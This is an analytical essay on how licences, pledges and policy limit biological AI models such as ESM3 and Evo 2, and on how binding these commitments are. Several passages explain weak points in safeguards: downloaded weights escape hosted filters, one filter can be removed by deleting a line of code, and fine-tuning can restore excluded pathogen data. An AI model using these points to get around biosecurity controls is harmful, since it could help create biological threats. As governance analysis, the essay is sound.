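# Use-restriction licences and public pledges as commitment devices for developers of biological AI models

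## Biological AI models and the limits their developers set

Biological AI models are trained mainly on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and predict or design molecules or genomes. Researchers use them to search for drugs, interpret mutations and engineer enzymes. The same abilities could help someone make a pathogen or a toxin, so some developers adopt biosecurity limits, which are restrictions intended to reduce deliberate or accidental biological harm. A developer may leave certain viruses out of the training data, ban weapons work in the licence, or publicly state which precautions it takes. Governments require few of these limits, so much depends on whether a licence or a public pledge can make anyone follow them.

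The size of the danger remains unsettled. Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, drew on interviews with more than 20 specialists. In the near term, they worried about redesigned sequences that evade the checks DNA manufacturers run on orders, and in the longer term about designs for pathogens more transmissible than those likely to arise in nature. They also reported uncertainty about how easily anyone could turn such a design into a physical organism. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, listed examples of worrying capabilities and judged that researchers had fully realised and validated only one, generating viral variants that evade immunity.

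### A protein model and a genome model

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional structures, and a protein's structure largely determines what it does. In June 2024, the start-up research lab EvolutionaryScale launched ESM3, a model that works on protein sequence, structure and function together (EvolutionaryScale, 2024). Biohub's *ESM3*, the developers' own account, describes how they converted these three properties into discrete symbols for billions of proteins, hid some of the symbols and trained the model to fill them in. To design a protein in the same way, a scientist specifies the few features that matter and the model fills in the rest step by step.

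In the main demonstration, the team gave ESM3 the structure of a few positions at the core of green fluorescent protein, the molecule that makes some jellyfish glow. They made 96 of its designs in the laboratory, and several glowed. One of these was very different from any known protein, but it was fifty times dimmer than the natural kind. A second round of 96 designs, starting from that protein, produced one about as bright as its natural relatives. It differs from the most similar of them at 96 of its 229 amino acids.

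The ESM models have since moved to Biohub, a non-profit started by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, which recruited the EvolutionaryScale team, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026). In May 2026, Biohub released ESMC, a newer protein language model, with a companion model that predicts structures (Biohub, 2026). Biohub's researchers used the companion model to design proteins that bind to five targets in cancer and immunology. Between 36% and 88% of the compact designs bound in laboratory tests, depending on the target.

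Evo 2 does comparable work on DNA. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) describes its training on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA and RNA, from more than 128,000 genomes, including those of bacteria, plants and humans. The model can process up to a million nucleotides at once. It predicted with over 90% accuracy which mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, were harmless and which might cause disease. It can also write new sequences up to the length of a simple bacterium's genome.

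### Weights, hosted use and downloaded use

Training produces the model weights, a file of numbers that the model needs to run. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without its developer's involvement. The largest version of ESM3 has 98 billion weights. Biohub's *ESMC 6B*, the download page for one version of ESMC, offers a file of 6 billion weights, which users can download to their own machines with a few lines of code.

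In hosted use, the weights stay with the developer. The user sends a request through a website or a programming interface (an API), and the developer's servers run the model and return only the answer. The developer can log each request, screen it, refuse it or close the account. Biohub's platform restricts certain keywords and sequences. A scientist who needs them fills in its *Request for Research Access* (2026), and the review takes up to 30 days. Biohub's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which lists permitted and forbidden uses, reserves the right to monitor use of its services and suspend users who break the rules.

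The developer loses all of those controls once a user downloads the model. It no longer sees the requests, and the user controls any filter that comes with the software. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose safety filter a user could disable by deleting one line of code. A developer can take the file off its website, but it cannot recall the copies. Users often fine-tune a downloaded model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset of their own, and then release the result under another name.

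Many developers offer both hosted access and downloadable weights. EvolutionaryScale ran a hosted service and released for download a version of ESM3 with 1.4 billion parameters (weights), a seventieth the size of the largest version. Arc published Evo 2's weights, code and training data in full, alongside a web interface called Evo Designer. When the same model is available both ways, users can avoid a filter on the hosted version by downloading the weights.

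### The forms a limit takes

Developers can first set limits when they choose the training data. Arc, for example, left pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms out of Evo 2's dataset, on the theory that a model will perform poorly on what it has never seen. Many of the experts whom Carter and colleagues interviewed doubted this, because developers build such models to handle unfamiliar cases. They had indirect evidence for their doubts. When the developers of OpenFold, an open protein-folding model, withheld broad groups of protein shapes from training, the model performed only slightly worse on those shapes. Some researchers would rather control the data before any developer receives it, and Crook and Pannu (2026) propose five tiers of biological data to help design such controls.

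Filtering happens when someone uses the model. Software checks the request or the output for signs of danger, such as resemblance to a sequence of concern (a genetic or protein sequence that helps make a pathogen or toxin harmful), and blocks anything it flags or sends it to a person for review. This works best when the software runs on a server the user cannot modify. A developer can also train the model itself to return nothing useful for risky inputs. Carter and colleagues thought this might be more effective than excluding data from training, although the developer first has to specify what counts as risky.

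Another option is managed access, in which a developer gives the model only to people it has checked, on terms that depend on the risk. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, sets out such a scheme. Its access rules tighten as a tool's risk level rises, according to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a researcher's summary.

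A use-restriction licence lets anyone have the weights but permits use only if the user avoids listed purposes, such as weapons development. An acceptable use policy contains a similar list but binds users only through a contract or licence. Biohub's policy, for instance, forbids users to reconstruct sequences of concern or get around its safety controls. Filters and suspensions can back such a rule when the model runs on a server. They don't protect a downloaded copy, so the rule's force there depends on the law and on somebody noticing the breach.

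Public promises address the developer's conduct rather than the user's. In the Responsible Development Framework that accompanied ESM3, the developers promised to communicate risks, evaluate their models before public deployment, take precautions, and keep governments and civil society informed. Other promises are collective, such as the commitments on protein design that more than 100 scientists had signed by the time Pannu and colleagues wrote. These promises change what a model can do or who can obtain it only if the developer acts on them.

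### How rare documented safeguards are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, has made the broadest count of biological AI models so far, funded by Sentinel Bio. Its staff searched three academic databases for papers on biology models released since September 2024 and found roughly 34,000 candidates. Language models screened these, first by title and abstract and then by full text, and extracted details from the papers that remained. The resulting database covers 1,196 models, with citation counts from February 2026. Researchers annotated 72 notable models by hand and checked every entry that reported a safeguard.

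Of all the models in the database, 3.2% had documented safeguards. That figure overstates the share for specialised biological models, because the database also includes frontier large language models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and 95% of those had safeguards. Among the biological models that are not frontier language models, the share was 1.4%.

The 3.2% share is only about 38 models, and according to Epoch more than half of those are frontier language models, which leaves around 17 biological ones. Epoch's breakdown of safeguards by type is consistent with that figure. Of the biological models, 65% used safety techniques applied after training (about eleven models), 35% filtered their training data (six) and 6% filtered requests or outputs during use (one). Some models used more than one type. An earlier Epoch survey, *Announcing expanded biology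 AI coverage*, had found safeguards in fewer than 3% of the models in its dataset.

For these percentages, Epoch counted only concrete actions as safeguards. Its instructions to the language model that extracted the data listed four kinds: removing hazardous data from training, testing for misuse before release, formally assessing risk before release, and using technical measures against hazardous output. Epoch's main text also mentions restrictions on who can access a model, and it reports risk assessments and evaluations separately, at 2.5% and 2.3% of models. The instructions expressly excluded statements of intent or values, so Epoch counted a paper as having no safeguard if its authors wrote only that benefits outweighed risks.

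These lists do not include licence clauses. A developer whose only precaution was a licence forbidding weapons work would most likely have been classified as "None described". The language model also worked from scientific papers, whereas a licence is usually in a separate file alongside the code or weights. The 1.4% therefore measures technical and procedural safeguards, not how many developers restrict use by licence or have signed a pledge.

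The count may miss some safeguards and include others that don't work. Epoch's staff rechecked the positive findings, but for most models nobody rechecked the negative ones, so any safeguards the software missed in those models were left out. Epoch also did not assess whether the safeguards work. It warns that when a developer leaves data out of training but releases the weights, a user can restore the missing ability by fine-tuning the model on that data. A search of published papers also misses most models that drug companies build and keep in-house.

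Still, errors of this sort would have to be very large to change the overall result. Epoch found that about 23% of the models had openly released weights and 3.8% were available only through an API. It also found 253 models fine-tuned from an existing one, 58 of them from ESM-2, the predecessor of ESM3. One developer's decision about what limits to set, if any, can carry over into dozens of later models.

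### Why so much rests on the developer's word

The U.S. government regulates dangerous biology largely through research funding. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which the administration released on 28 July 2026, contains the current rules. It bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, broadly work that makes a biological agent more harmful. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years.

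The policy does not bind developers that take no federal money. Under the policy, such institutions are "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight, and failure to do so may affect their eligibility for federal funds later. That threat means little to a laboratory funded by a wealthy donor or venture capital. According to a footnote, stopping dangerous research by all U.S. entities would take additional legislation. However, a university that receives federal life-science funds must also look for and report dangerous projects that it funds from other sources.

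A second gap matters more for model developers. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including building models and using them to design novel biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify a dangerous agent that came out of such work. Even a federally funded team can therefore train a genome model on any viral data without breaching it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) noted that the administration chose to have an interagency group monitor developments in AI and biology instead of prohibiting funding for such research.

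Rules aimed at the models themselves have fared no better. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models trained primarily on biological sequence data using more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. ESMC 6B, at 2.37 × 10²³, would have qualified, but the new administration revoked the order in January 2025. Pannu and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act excludes models used only for scientific research. Export controls remain in force, but in 2023 Moulange and colleagues found it unclear how they apply to biological design tools, partly because the Commerce Department's rules exempt most software posted publicly online.

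When a privately funded developer says that it leaves out pathogen data or forbids weapons work, it has usually chosen that limit itself and can usually change it. Under Biohub's acceptable use policy, for example, users of the hosted service face monitoring and may lose access, while Biohub may change the policy "at any time". Whether a licence or pledge restrains a model's users is therefore a separate question from whether it restrains the developer.

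## What makes a commitment binding

A developer can drop a limit it set for itself when the limit becomes inconvenient, unless it has already made doing so damaging to itself or impossible. An arrangement that does this is called a commitment device. Economists and political scientists worked out the theory for haggling, nuclear deterrence and dieting, and most of it also applies to model developers.

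### Binding oneself and binding others

In the classic example, from the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), a buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If he says he won't go higher, the seller has no reason to believe him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 or forfeit $5,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000, which is more than it is worth to him. It therefore makes sense for him to refuse, and a seller who knows about the bet can see that. Schelling described the essence of such tactics as "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice".

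An old example of a binding commitment is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering towards it. The social theorist Jon Elster built a general account of how people bind themselves around this story. The opening chapter of his book, *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), lists the methods: people remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay it, or avoid learning that it exists.

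Elster later came to doubt that political constitutions are a form of self-binding. *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2000) cites the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that political actors want to tie other people's hands, never their own. Elster thought this too stark but closer to the truth than his own earlier view, and he pointed out that Ulysses also constrained his rowers, by putting wax in their ears. A use-restriction licence likewise constrains other people, by limiting what they may do with the model, while a developer's pledge to test every model before release constrains the developer, if it holds at all.

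Economists who study self-control define commitment devices more narrowly. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Contracts*, count an arrangement as a commitment device only if its main purpose is to help someone carry out their own plans, and they exclude arrangements meant to influence others. Schelling's wider definition fits better here because the narrower one would rule out much of what model developers do, since they usually want governments, funders and other scientists to believe that their limits will last.

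Bryan and colleagues place commitments on a scale from hard to soft. A savings account that forfeits interest after a missed deposit is hard, because failure costs money. A separate account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation" is soft, because the only penalty for spending the money on something else is psychological. For a developer, a page of principles on its website is near the soft end, and a grant that it must repay if it drops a promised limit is near the hard end. Bryan and colleagues observed that soft commitments seem more common than hard ones, although economists have little satisfactory theory of why soft ones work.

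### Signals, norms and cheap talk

A developer can show that it takes biosecurity seriously without committing itself to anything. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways a government can make its intentions believable. It can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or it can tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it backs down, for instance by making a public threat that voters would punish it for abandoning. In *International Institutions*, Martin (2010) credits this distinction with separating signalling from commitment, which scholars of international relations had often confused.

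Suppose a developer spends a year testing a model for misuse before releasing it. The expense suggests that the developer cares about misuse, because an indifferent one probably wouldn't bother. But the money is gone whatever the developer does next, so having spent it doesn't deter the developer from skipping the tests on its next model. If a funder can reclaim a grant when the developer skips those tests, the developer has tied its hands. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war.

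Many real acts impose one cost when they are taken and another if they are reversed, as Slantchev argues about military moves. Hiring a biosecurity team, for example, means paying salaries, and dismissing the team later might cause a scandal. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds instalment costs, which the sender of a signal will pay in the future whatever happens, and reducible costs, which the sender pays now and can offset later by keeping its word. A deposit that a developer gets back if it keeps to a limit would be a reducible cost.

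Quek then tested all four kinds in experiments. Each made a signal more believable when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. The experiments measured whether people believed a signal, not whether its sender would have followed through, but they suggest that small gestures add little credibility.

A signal of intent is evidence of what a developer plans at the time. It becomes a commitment only to the extent that the developer would lose something by changing its plan. With cheap talk, the developer loses nothing by making a statement or by going back on it, but the statement can still be informative. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) describes models in which cheap talk about several issues conveys information that cheap talk about one issue could not. A developer that ranks its worries about a model may reveal something even if it would exaggerate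 each worry taken alone, but the ranking does not stop it from acting differently later.

A norm is a shared expectation about how people in a field behave. It applies even to developers that never promised anything, and it affects how strongly a promise binds those that did. If protein designers think it disgraceful to release a model without a risk assessment, a developer that does so will lose standing with them. A developer that breaks a promise to assess risks will suffer little if other protein designers don't care whether it does.

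The same statement can commit one developer but not another. Schelling thought that a loud declaration could be enough by itself if retreating would bring the speaker an intolerable loss of prestige, everyone would know of the retreat, and the other side understood this.

### The exit-cost condition

These ideas fit into one inequality. Let G be what a developer expects to gain by dropping a limit, perhaps from more users, a better model or less work. It keeps the limit if

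G < d(L + R) + S

The right-hand side is the exit cost. d is the chance that somebody notices the change, and L and R are the legal and reputational losses the developer expects if that happens. S is the cost of switching, such as the cost of retraining a model, which the developer pays whether or not anyone notices.

The table uses invented numbers to show how the parts interact. It fixes G = 5, R = 4 and S = 0.5, in whatever units the developer uses to compare money with reputation, and varies the chance of notice and the legal loss.

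| d | L | Exit cost | Result when G = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 × 4 + 0.5 = 1.7 | The limit goes |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 × 4 + 0.5 = 4.1 | The limit goes |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.3 × 7 + 0.5 = 2.6 | The limit goes |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.9 × 7 + 0.5 = 6.8 | The limit stays |

Neither better monitoring nor the legal penalty is enough on its own to keep the limit in place. With no legal loss, even certain detection would raise the exit cost only to 4.5. With a detection chance of 0.3, the legal loss would have to exceed 11. The losses are multiplied by the chance of detection, so a strict contract is weak if nobody can observe a breach, as is close monitoring if a breach has no consequences.

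G can also rise after the developer makes its promise. A rival may release a less restricted model, or a customer may offer a large contract for the forbidden use. At G = 7, even the commitment in the last row of the table fails. Some limits hold because the developer doesn't want to drop them, so G is zero or negative. The commitment device then has no effect, and years of compliance are poor evidence that it would hold under pressure.

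The condition is a simplification. It treats the developer as a single calculating body, although an executive who is about to leave may suffer little of the reputational damage. It also uses one figure for the chance that a change is noticed, but a funder with access to internal records might learn of a change that the public never hears about. If the developer announces the change itself, d is 1 and whether the commitment binds depends on the size of the losses.

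Whether a licence restrains users depends on what they expect to lose by breaking it. A university laboratory that depends on grants could lose a great deal if it were caught. Someone secretly trying to make a toxin expects to go unnoticed and probably cares little about a reputation for respecting licences. A licence could therefore restrain the laboratory but not the would-be poisoner, and it could have no effect on the developer that wrote it.

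### Five tests for a licence or pledge

Five features make a commitment harder to abandon, or keep it hard to abandon for longer: the promise is specific, a breach is visible, someone has both the right and the ability to act on a breach, the developer would lose something significant by withdrawing, and the promise survives a change of owner. Each feature can be used to test a commitment.

Vague promises let their makers argue afterwards that they kept them. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) gives the example of the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan, which declared in 1950 that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. It had not settled the base figures, so nobody could have checked later whether a country had received a bonus or a cut, and the incentive plan "suffered from implausibility". A developer's promise to "take precautions"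 has the same defect. A promise to leave every virus that infects humans out of the training data for a named series of models is much harder to reinterpret. Schelling also warned that any visible means of escape may make a threat less credible, and Biohub's policy openly includes one by allowing Biohub to change it "at any time".

A developer can stake its reputation only where others can see both what it promised and what it did. Outsiders can't see much of the relevant conduct, such as how carefully staff tested a model. In such cases, Schelling suggested tying the bargain to something observable, as when a firm pays a salesman by his sales because it can't measure his effort. A developer could promise to publish a test report at least a month before each release. Outsiders could check the date, although a careless developer might still publish a poor report on time.

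Somebody must also have the standing to respond if the commitment is broken. Textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges, and Schelling explained that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise." People lend to a company partly because they can take it to court if it doesn't pay. A pledge addressed to society at large may give nobody a claim, and even a person who has a claim needs evidence, money and a reason to pursue it.

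How much a developer loses by abandoning a commitment depends on what it needs from the people it would disappoint. A laboratory that relies on one funder with strong views on biosecurity has much to lose, while a company with its own income and no academic ties may have very little. Schelling observed that many agreements hold only because the future deals that trust makes possible are worth more than the gain from cheating now. A company that expects to close next year has few future deals to lose, so it has less reason to keep its commitment.

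A sale can immediately remove much of the penalty for abandoning a commitment. Such transfers already happen: the ESM models have passed from EvolutionaryScale to Biohub. A contract can require any buyer to take on the seller's promises, but reputation is harder to transfer because a new owner can truthfully say that it never made those promises. A pledge made in a company's name therefore needs an explicit provision for successors or a new pledge from the buyer.

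Strength on one test can make up for some weakness on another, but the main exception is visibility. If nobody can see a breach, the chance of detection, d, is close to zero, and only the switching cost discourages the developer from breaking the commitment. That cost may also be small for a limit on training data, since fine-tuning can undo the limit.

### When the developer can waive its own clause

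If a licence forbids users to design toxins, users make that promise to the developer, and the recipient of a promise can usually waive it. The developer can give one user separate permission, ignore a breach, or publish the next version under a permissive licence. None of these acts violates the licence, so the developer faces no legal penalty. The clause may therefore restrain users without binding the developer, except through any reputation the developer has staked on keeping it.

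Political thinkers faced this problem with kings, who make the laws that are supposed to bind them. *Ulysses Unbound* quotes Spinoza's answer that kings usually instruct their judges to disregard even a royal command if it violates established law. Spinoza compared such judges to Ulysses' crew, who obeyed him by refusing to untie him. A developer could do something similar by signing a contract with a clause that it can't waive or change without an outside body's consent.

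However, the outside body might give in. In Schelling's story, the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from his bet. A contract of this kind often just moves the negotiation to somebody else. Schelling mentioned two ways to make it firmer. The buyer could bet with so many people that getting them all to agree would be prohibitively expensive, or the third party could be an institution whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating. A biosecurity organisation that held such contracts with dozens of developers might be such an institution, because one easy waiver would damage its standing with all the others.

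### Weights that cannot be recalled

Publishing model weights is a nearly perfect commitment device, but it commits the developer to openness. Once other people have copies, the developer cannot undo the release. Withholding weights is not permanent in the same way, because the developer can still publish them later.

A developer that withholds a model has to keep to that decision every time the question comes up, because a single release can't be undone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year there is a 10% chance that the developer will give up and publish. Its chance of holding out for ten years is then 0.9^10, or about 35%. If it publishes in the fourth year and regrets it in the fifth, readopting the limit will cover only its later models.

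Punishment after the fact is less useful when a developer releases a model's weights than when it hosts the model. If a developer switches off a filter on a hosted model, critics may persuade it to switch the filter back on, and the exposure may last only weeks. After a release of weights, a lawsuit or scandal can hurt the developer without retrieving any copies, so the prospect of that harm has to deter the developer beforehand. Delay, a method of self-binding in *Ulysses Revisited*, suits this problem well. If a developer must announce a release three months ahead, staff, funders and outside scientists can object while the decision is still reversible.

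A developer can also make restraint harder to undo. Schelling noted that two countries that agree not to use an island for military purposes may have to destroy the island's usefulness. The nearest equivalent would be to delete a dangerous model's weights and refuse to train another. The developer would then have to pay for the training again to reverse its decision, but it could usually still do so because the data and methods needed to rebuild the model usually still exist.

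### Binding oneself to a mistake

A firm commitment can hold someone to a mistake. Bryan and colleagues describe a runner, Rachel, who signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks during a ten-mile training session. If the penalty is too small, she walks anyway and loses the money. A penalty large enough to keep her running can still make her worse off if she misjudged, when she signed, how much the run would hurt. They find it natural to assume that the Rachel who is already running knows more about the pain than the Rachel who signed. In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2026) raises a similar question about the Odyssey when he asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust.

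The worry about binding future decisions is serious for biological models because experts disagree about which limits work, including whether leaving data out of training does. A developer that committed to excluding such data for ten years might hinder vaccine research without stopping anyone from doing harm. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, discusses the same worry about constitutions, whose critics question why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people now.

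Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states generally avoid binding promises to fight because they fear being drawn into the wrong war. He finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 contains flexible language that gives its members some say over whether they must fight. Reiter does not claim that the same preference holds for other kinds of decisions, where inflexibility may do less harm. Still, a developer unsure about the limits it is committing to would have a similar reason to prefer loose wording.

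Developers can answer the objection by allowing exit on stated grounds. A developer might promise to keep a data exclusion unless an independent panel finds that it does not reduce risk, and to give 90 days' notice of any change. If the panel finds this, the developer avoids most of the legal and reputational losses from dropping the exclusion. In the invented example, the exit cost falls from 6.8 to about 0.5, and the developer drops the limit, as it should. Without such a finding, the full exit cost remains. If the promise sets a minimum, the developer can tighten its limits without an exit clause.

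The grounds for dropping or relaxing a limit have to be narrow. Reiter finds no clear violations of alliance treaties since 1945 once he takes their flexible language into account, but treaties that leave their members so much room are easy to comply with. A clause that let a developer drop a limit "if circumstances change" would allow much the same freedom. Schelling expected anyone who wanted to retreat to try to reinterpret the original promise, so the grounds should refer to events that outsiders can check, and someone other than the developer should decide whether they have occurred. It also makes sense to demand stronger evidence before a developer publishes weights than before it relaxes a filter on a hosted model, because only the filter change can be reversed.

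## What the licences of biological models forbid

A model licence mostly binds the user, who agrees to use the model only for certain purposes, to pass the terms on and to stop if the developer withdraws permission. The developer promises little beyond the permission itself. The licences of well-known biological models differ widely in what they forbid, and most are much more specific about commercial use than about biological harm.

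### From open source to Responsible AI Licences

Open-source software licences traditionally allow use for any purpose. Arc released Evo 2 under one of them, Apache 2.0. Anyone who passes the model on must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed, but the licence doesn't restrict how the model is used. It doesn't stop anyone from training Evo 2 further on the viruses that Arc left out of its data.

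Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) keep most of this openness but add a list of forbidden uses. Contractor, McDuff, Haines and colleagues (2022) argued in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* that developers could use them to share code and models while ruling out harmful applications. The image generator Stable Diffusion came out the same year under a RAIL licence that forbids uses such as exploiting minors and giving medical advice.

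The list of forbidden uses is meant to bind everyone who later receives the model. A laboratory that fine-tunes the weights and publishes the result must include the same restrictions in its own terms, as an enforceable provision, and tell the next users about them. Those users take on the same duty if they share the model again. They can set other terms, such as a price, but must keep the restrictions. This resembles copyleft, the rule in some software licences that modified versions must stay open source. If somebody shares the model without the terms, it is uncertain whether a court would hold the next recipient to them.

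Licences for biological models borrow from both Apache and RAIL. The ESM3 licence reproduces much of Apache's text, including its rules on contributions, patents and notice files, and adds a section of use restrictions. RAIL's influence is visible in Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome API Additional Terms of Service* (2025), which govern hosted use of a model that predicts how DNA sequences regulate genes. Users who share AlphaGenome's output under their own terms must include Google's use restrictions "as an enforceable provision", a phrase that also appears in Stable Diffusion's licence.

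### Who may use the models

EvolutionaryScale's *Community License Agreement*, the 2024 licence for the downloadable version of ESM3, is open to universities, non-profits, research institutes and government bodies. It excludes companies and bans drug discovery, even by non-profits.

EvolutionaryScale's later Cambrian licences, written for its ESMC models, set different terms for different model sizes. The *Cambrian Open License Agreement* lets anyone, including companies, use the smallest model, which has 300 million weights. The 600-million-weight model and ESM3 come under a separate non-commercial licence. Drug companies could pay to run all three sizes of ESMC on SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning platform, under the *Cambrian Inference Clickthrough License Agreement*.

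Google DeepMind also separates commercial from non-commercial users of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures that proteins form with DNA, RNA and small drug-like molecules. The request form for the model's weights, *AlphaFold 3*, offers them only to people at non-commercial organisations, and Google decides each request at its sole discretion. The form also describes the source code as non-commercial, but Google DeepMind now publishes that code under Apache 2.0, so a company can run the code but not the trained model.

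Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) set similar limits on the model's weights, allowing use by individuals and non-commercial organisations, with an exception for journalism. InstaDeep (2025), a British AI company, permits free non-commercial use of its models and asks other users to request a separate licence.

None of these rules separates safe users from dangerous ones. They exclude a drug company with its own biosafety staff but admit a university researcher with bad intentions.

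### The biological uses they rule out

The ESM3 licence restricts commercial use, drug discovery and the training of rival models, but it has no biosecurity clause of its own. It incorporates EvolutionaryScale's acceptable use policy by reference, so anyone who accepts the licence also accepts the policy. If the two conflict, the stricter rule applies.

EvolutionaryScale's acceptable use policy of 26 June 2024 does not mention weapons, pathogens or toxins. Its only specific biosecurity rule requires users to disclose any "Sequence of Concern" use and keep to the purposes they have described, and EvolutionaryScale may limit their use in response. The policy does not define "Sequence of Concern" and refers readers to the customer's main agreement for undefined terms. The ESM3 licence does not define the term either.

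The policy also forbids any use that is "dangerous, harmful, or otherwise objectionable", as EvolutionaryScale determines in its sole discretion. Making a toxin weapon would surely qualify, but the clause is so broad that a user cannot tell in advance what else it covers.

EvolutionaryScale seems to have written the policy for hosted services. The penalties it mentions are suspending or ending a customer's access, which would not affect someone who runs ESM3 on a university server. The Cambrian licences still refer to the policy in the same way. Biohub's later policy is more explicit. It names weapons development and forbids activities that violate biosafety or biosecurity standards.

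The AlphaGenome weight terms ban "dangerous, illegal or malicious activities". Their examples are selling illegal substances, explaining how to make or obtain them, and getting around safety filters. None of these examples mentions pathogens. In its terms for the hosted version, Google DeepMind uses nearly the same phrase and lists sharing one's login credentials, even with a colleague, as another example.

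The terms for AlphaFold 3's model weights forbid unlawful use and refer to a separate Prohibited Use Policy, which bans commercial activity, including research on behalf of companies.

InstaDeep forbids "illegal harmful, or malicious activities". A comma seems to be missing after "illegal", and without it a reader could argue that harmful conduct is banned only if it is also illegal. The clause gives the example of content that breaks the law or infringes somebody's rights, and copyright is the only right it names.

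NVIDIA's open model licence, which is written for AI models in general, instead protects a model's safety guardrails, whatever the user's purpose. Under the April 2025 wording, users automatically lost their rights under the licence if they disabled or weakened a guardrail. A later version added an exception for users who put in a "substantially similar" guardrail suited to their use, so a laboratory could replace a filter that blocks its legitimate work.

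The guardrail clause is useful only if the model has guardrails. Many biological models are just weights with no filter, so somebody could use one to design a toxin without bypassing any safety mechanism. It is also unclear whether the clause covers data left out of training. A developer might call the gap a "technical limitation" that fine-tuning circumvents, but a user could answer that fine-tuning had disabled nothing "contained in the Model". NVIDIA (2026) has since issued an agreement for models that it intends people to use "permissively".

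Profluent's proposed licence for OpenCRISPR-1, a gene editor the company designed with its language models, bans specific biological uses. The release consists of a protein sequence and a guide RNA, without model weights. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the licence bans editing the human germline (changes that children would inherit) and producing plants that cannot reproduce. It also bans any other purpose "generally considered in the scientific or medical community to be unethical", which the firm calls a somewhat subjective test.

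These restrictions are about ethics more than biosecurity, and not every user has to sign a licence. As of May 2024, Profluent required a signed licence for commercial therapeutic uses, according to its FAQ.

### How the terms reach later recipients

Under the ESM3 licence, anyone who shares the model or a modified version must include a copy of the agreement and must not share either version with companies. The licence also treats any use of the model as acceptance of its terms. EvolutionaryScale evidently meant every later user to have a direct agreement with it, even if they got the model from someone else.

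The Cambrian Open licence extends this duty to the model's outputs and to proteins derived from them, so a biologist who emails a designed sequence to a colleague should attach the agreement. People probably forget to. A protein sequence is a string of letters that doesn't show which model produced it.

Google restricts sharing of AlphaFold 3's weights more tightly than sharing of AlphaGenome's. AlphaFold 3 users may not share the weights outside their organisation, and HKU tells each user to obtain a personal copy. AlphaGenome users may redistribute the weights with a copy of the terms and a notice file. If they share the weights privately, they must ensure that the recipient is a non-commercial organisation that will use them only for non-commercial purposes. The terms do not also require them to check whether the recipient is likely to do something dangerous, although a general rule forbids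 users to let others misuse the model.

InstaDeep does not let users license or resell copies of its models. Anyone who trains a new model on the outputs of an InstaDeep model must keep the new model non-commercial and release it under the same licence.

When a model reaches users through another company's platform, the developer may have no agreement with them. Benchling's *Third-Party Model Terms* (2026) address this for models from the company Boltz, which customers can run from Benchling's laboratory software. Customers agree that Boltz is a third-party beneficiary, so it can enforce its terms against them directly. A developer could use the same kind of clause to enforce biosecurity rules.

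### Changing the terms and responding to a breach

EvolutionaryScale may amend the ESM3 licence, with "reasonable efforts" to notify users of changes that could hurt them. It can also change the biological rules without amending the licence, because the licence incorporates the acceptable use policy, including any updates. Changes to the policy bind existing users after 30 days or on a later date that EvolutionaryScale sets.

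Google generally gives AlphaGenome users 14 days' notice before changing the terms, but none when it changes them for legal reasons. Users who disagree with a change must stop using the model. InstaDeep's licence has no amendment clause and grants "irrevocable" permission, but InstaDeep may end that permission as soon as it reasonably suspects a breach.

The same powers let a developer delete a restriction, and neither EvolutionaryScale nor Google promises ESM3 or AlphaGenome users that a ban on dangerous use will stay. Both state that failing to enforce a right does not waive it, so they can overlook one breach and act on the next. EvolutionaryScale may transfer its agreements freely, so a buyer can acquire the power to enforce and rewrite the terms. Biohub relicensed the ESM family in 2026.

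If a user breaches the terms, the developer can usually withdraw permission to use the model. The 2024 ESM3 licence, unusually, has no general termination clause, only one that ends patent rights if the user starts a patent lawsuit. The Cambrian Open licence does have a general termination clause, and if EvolutionaryScale terminates the licence, the user must delete the model and everything it produced.

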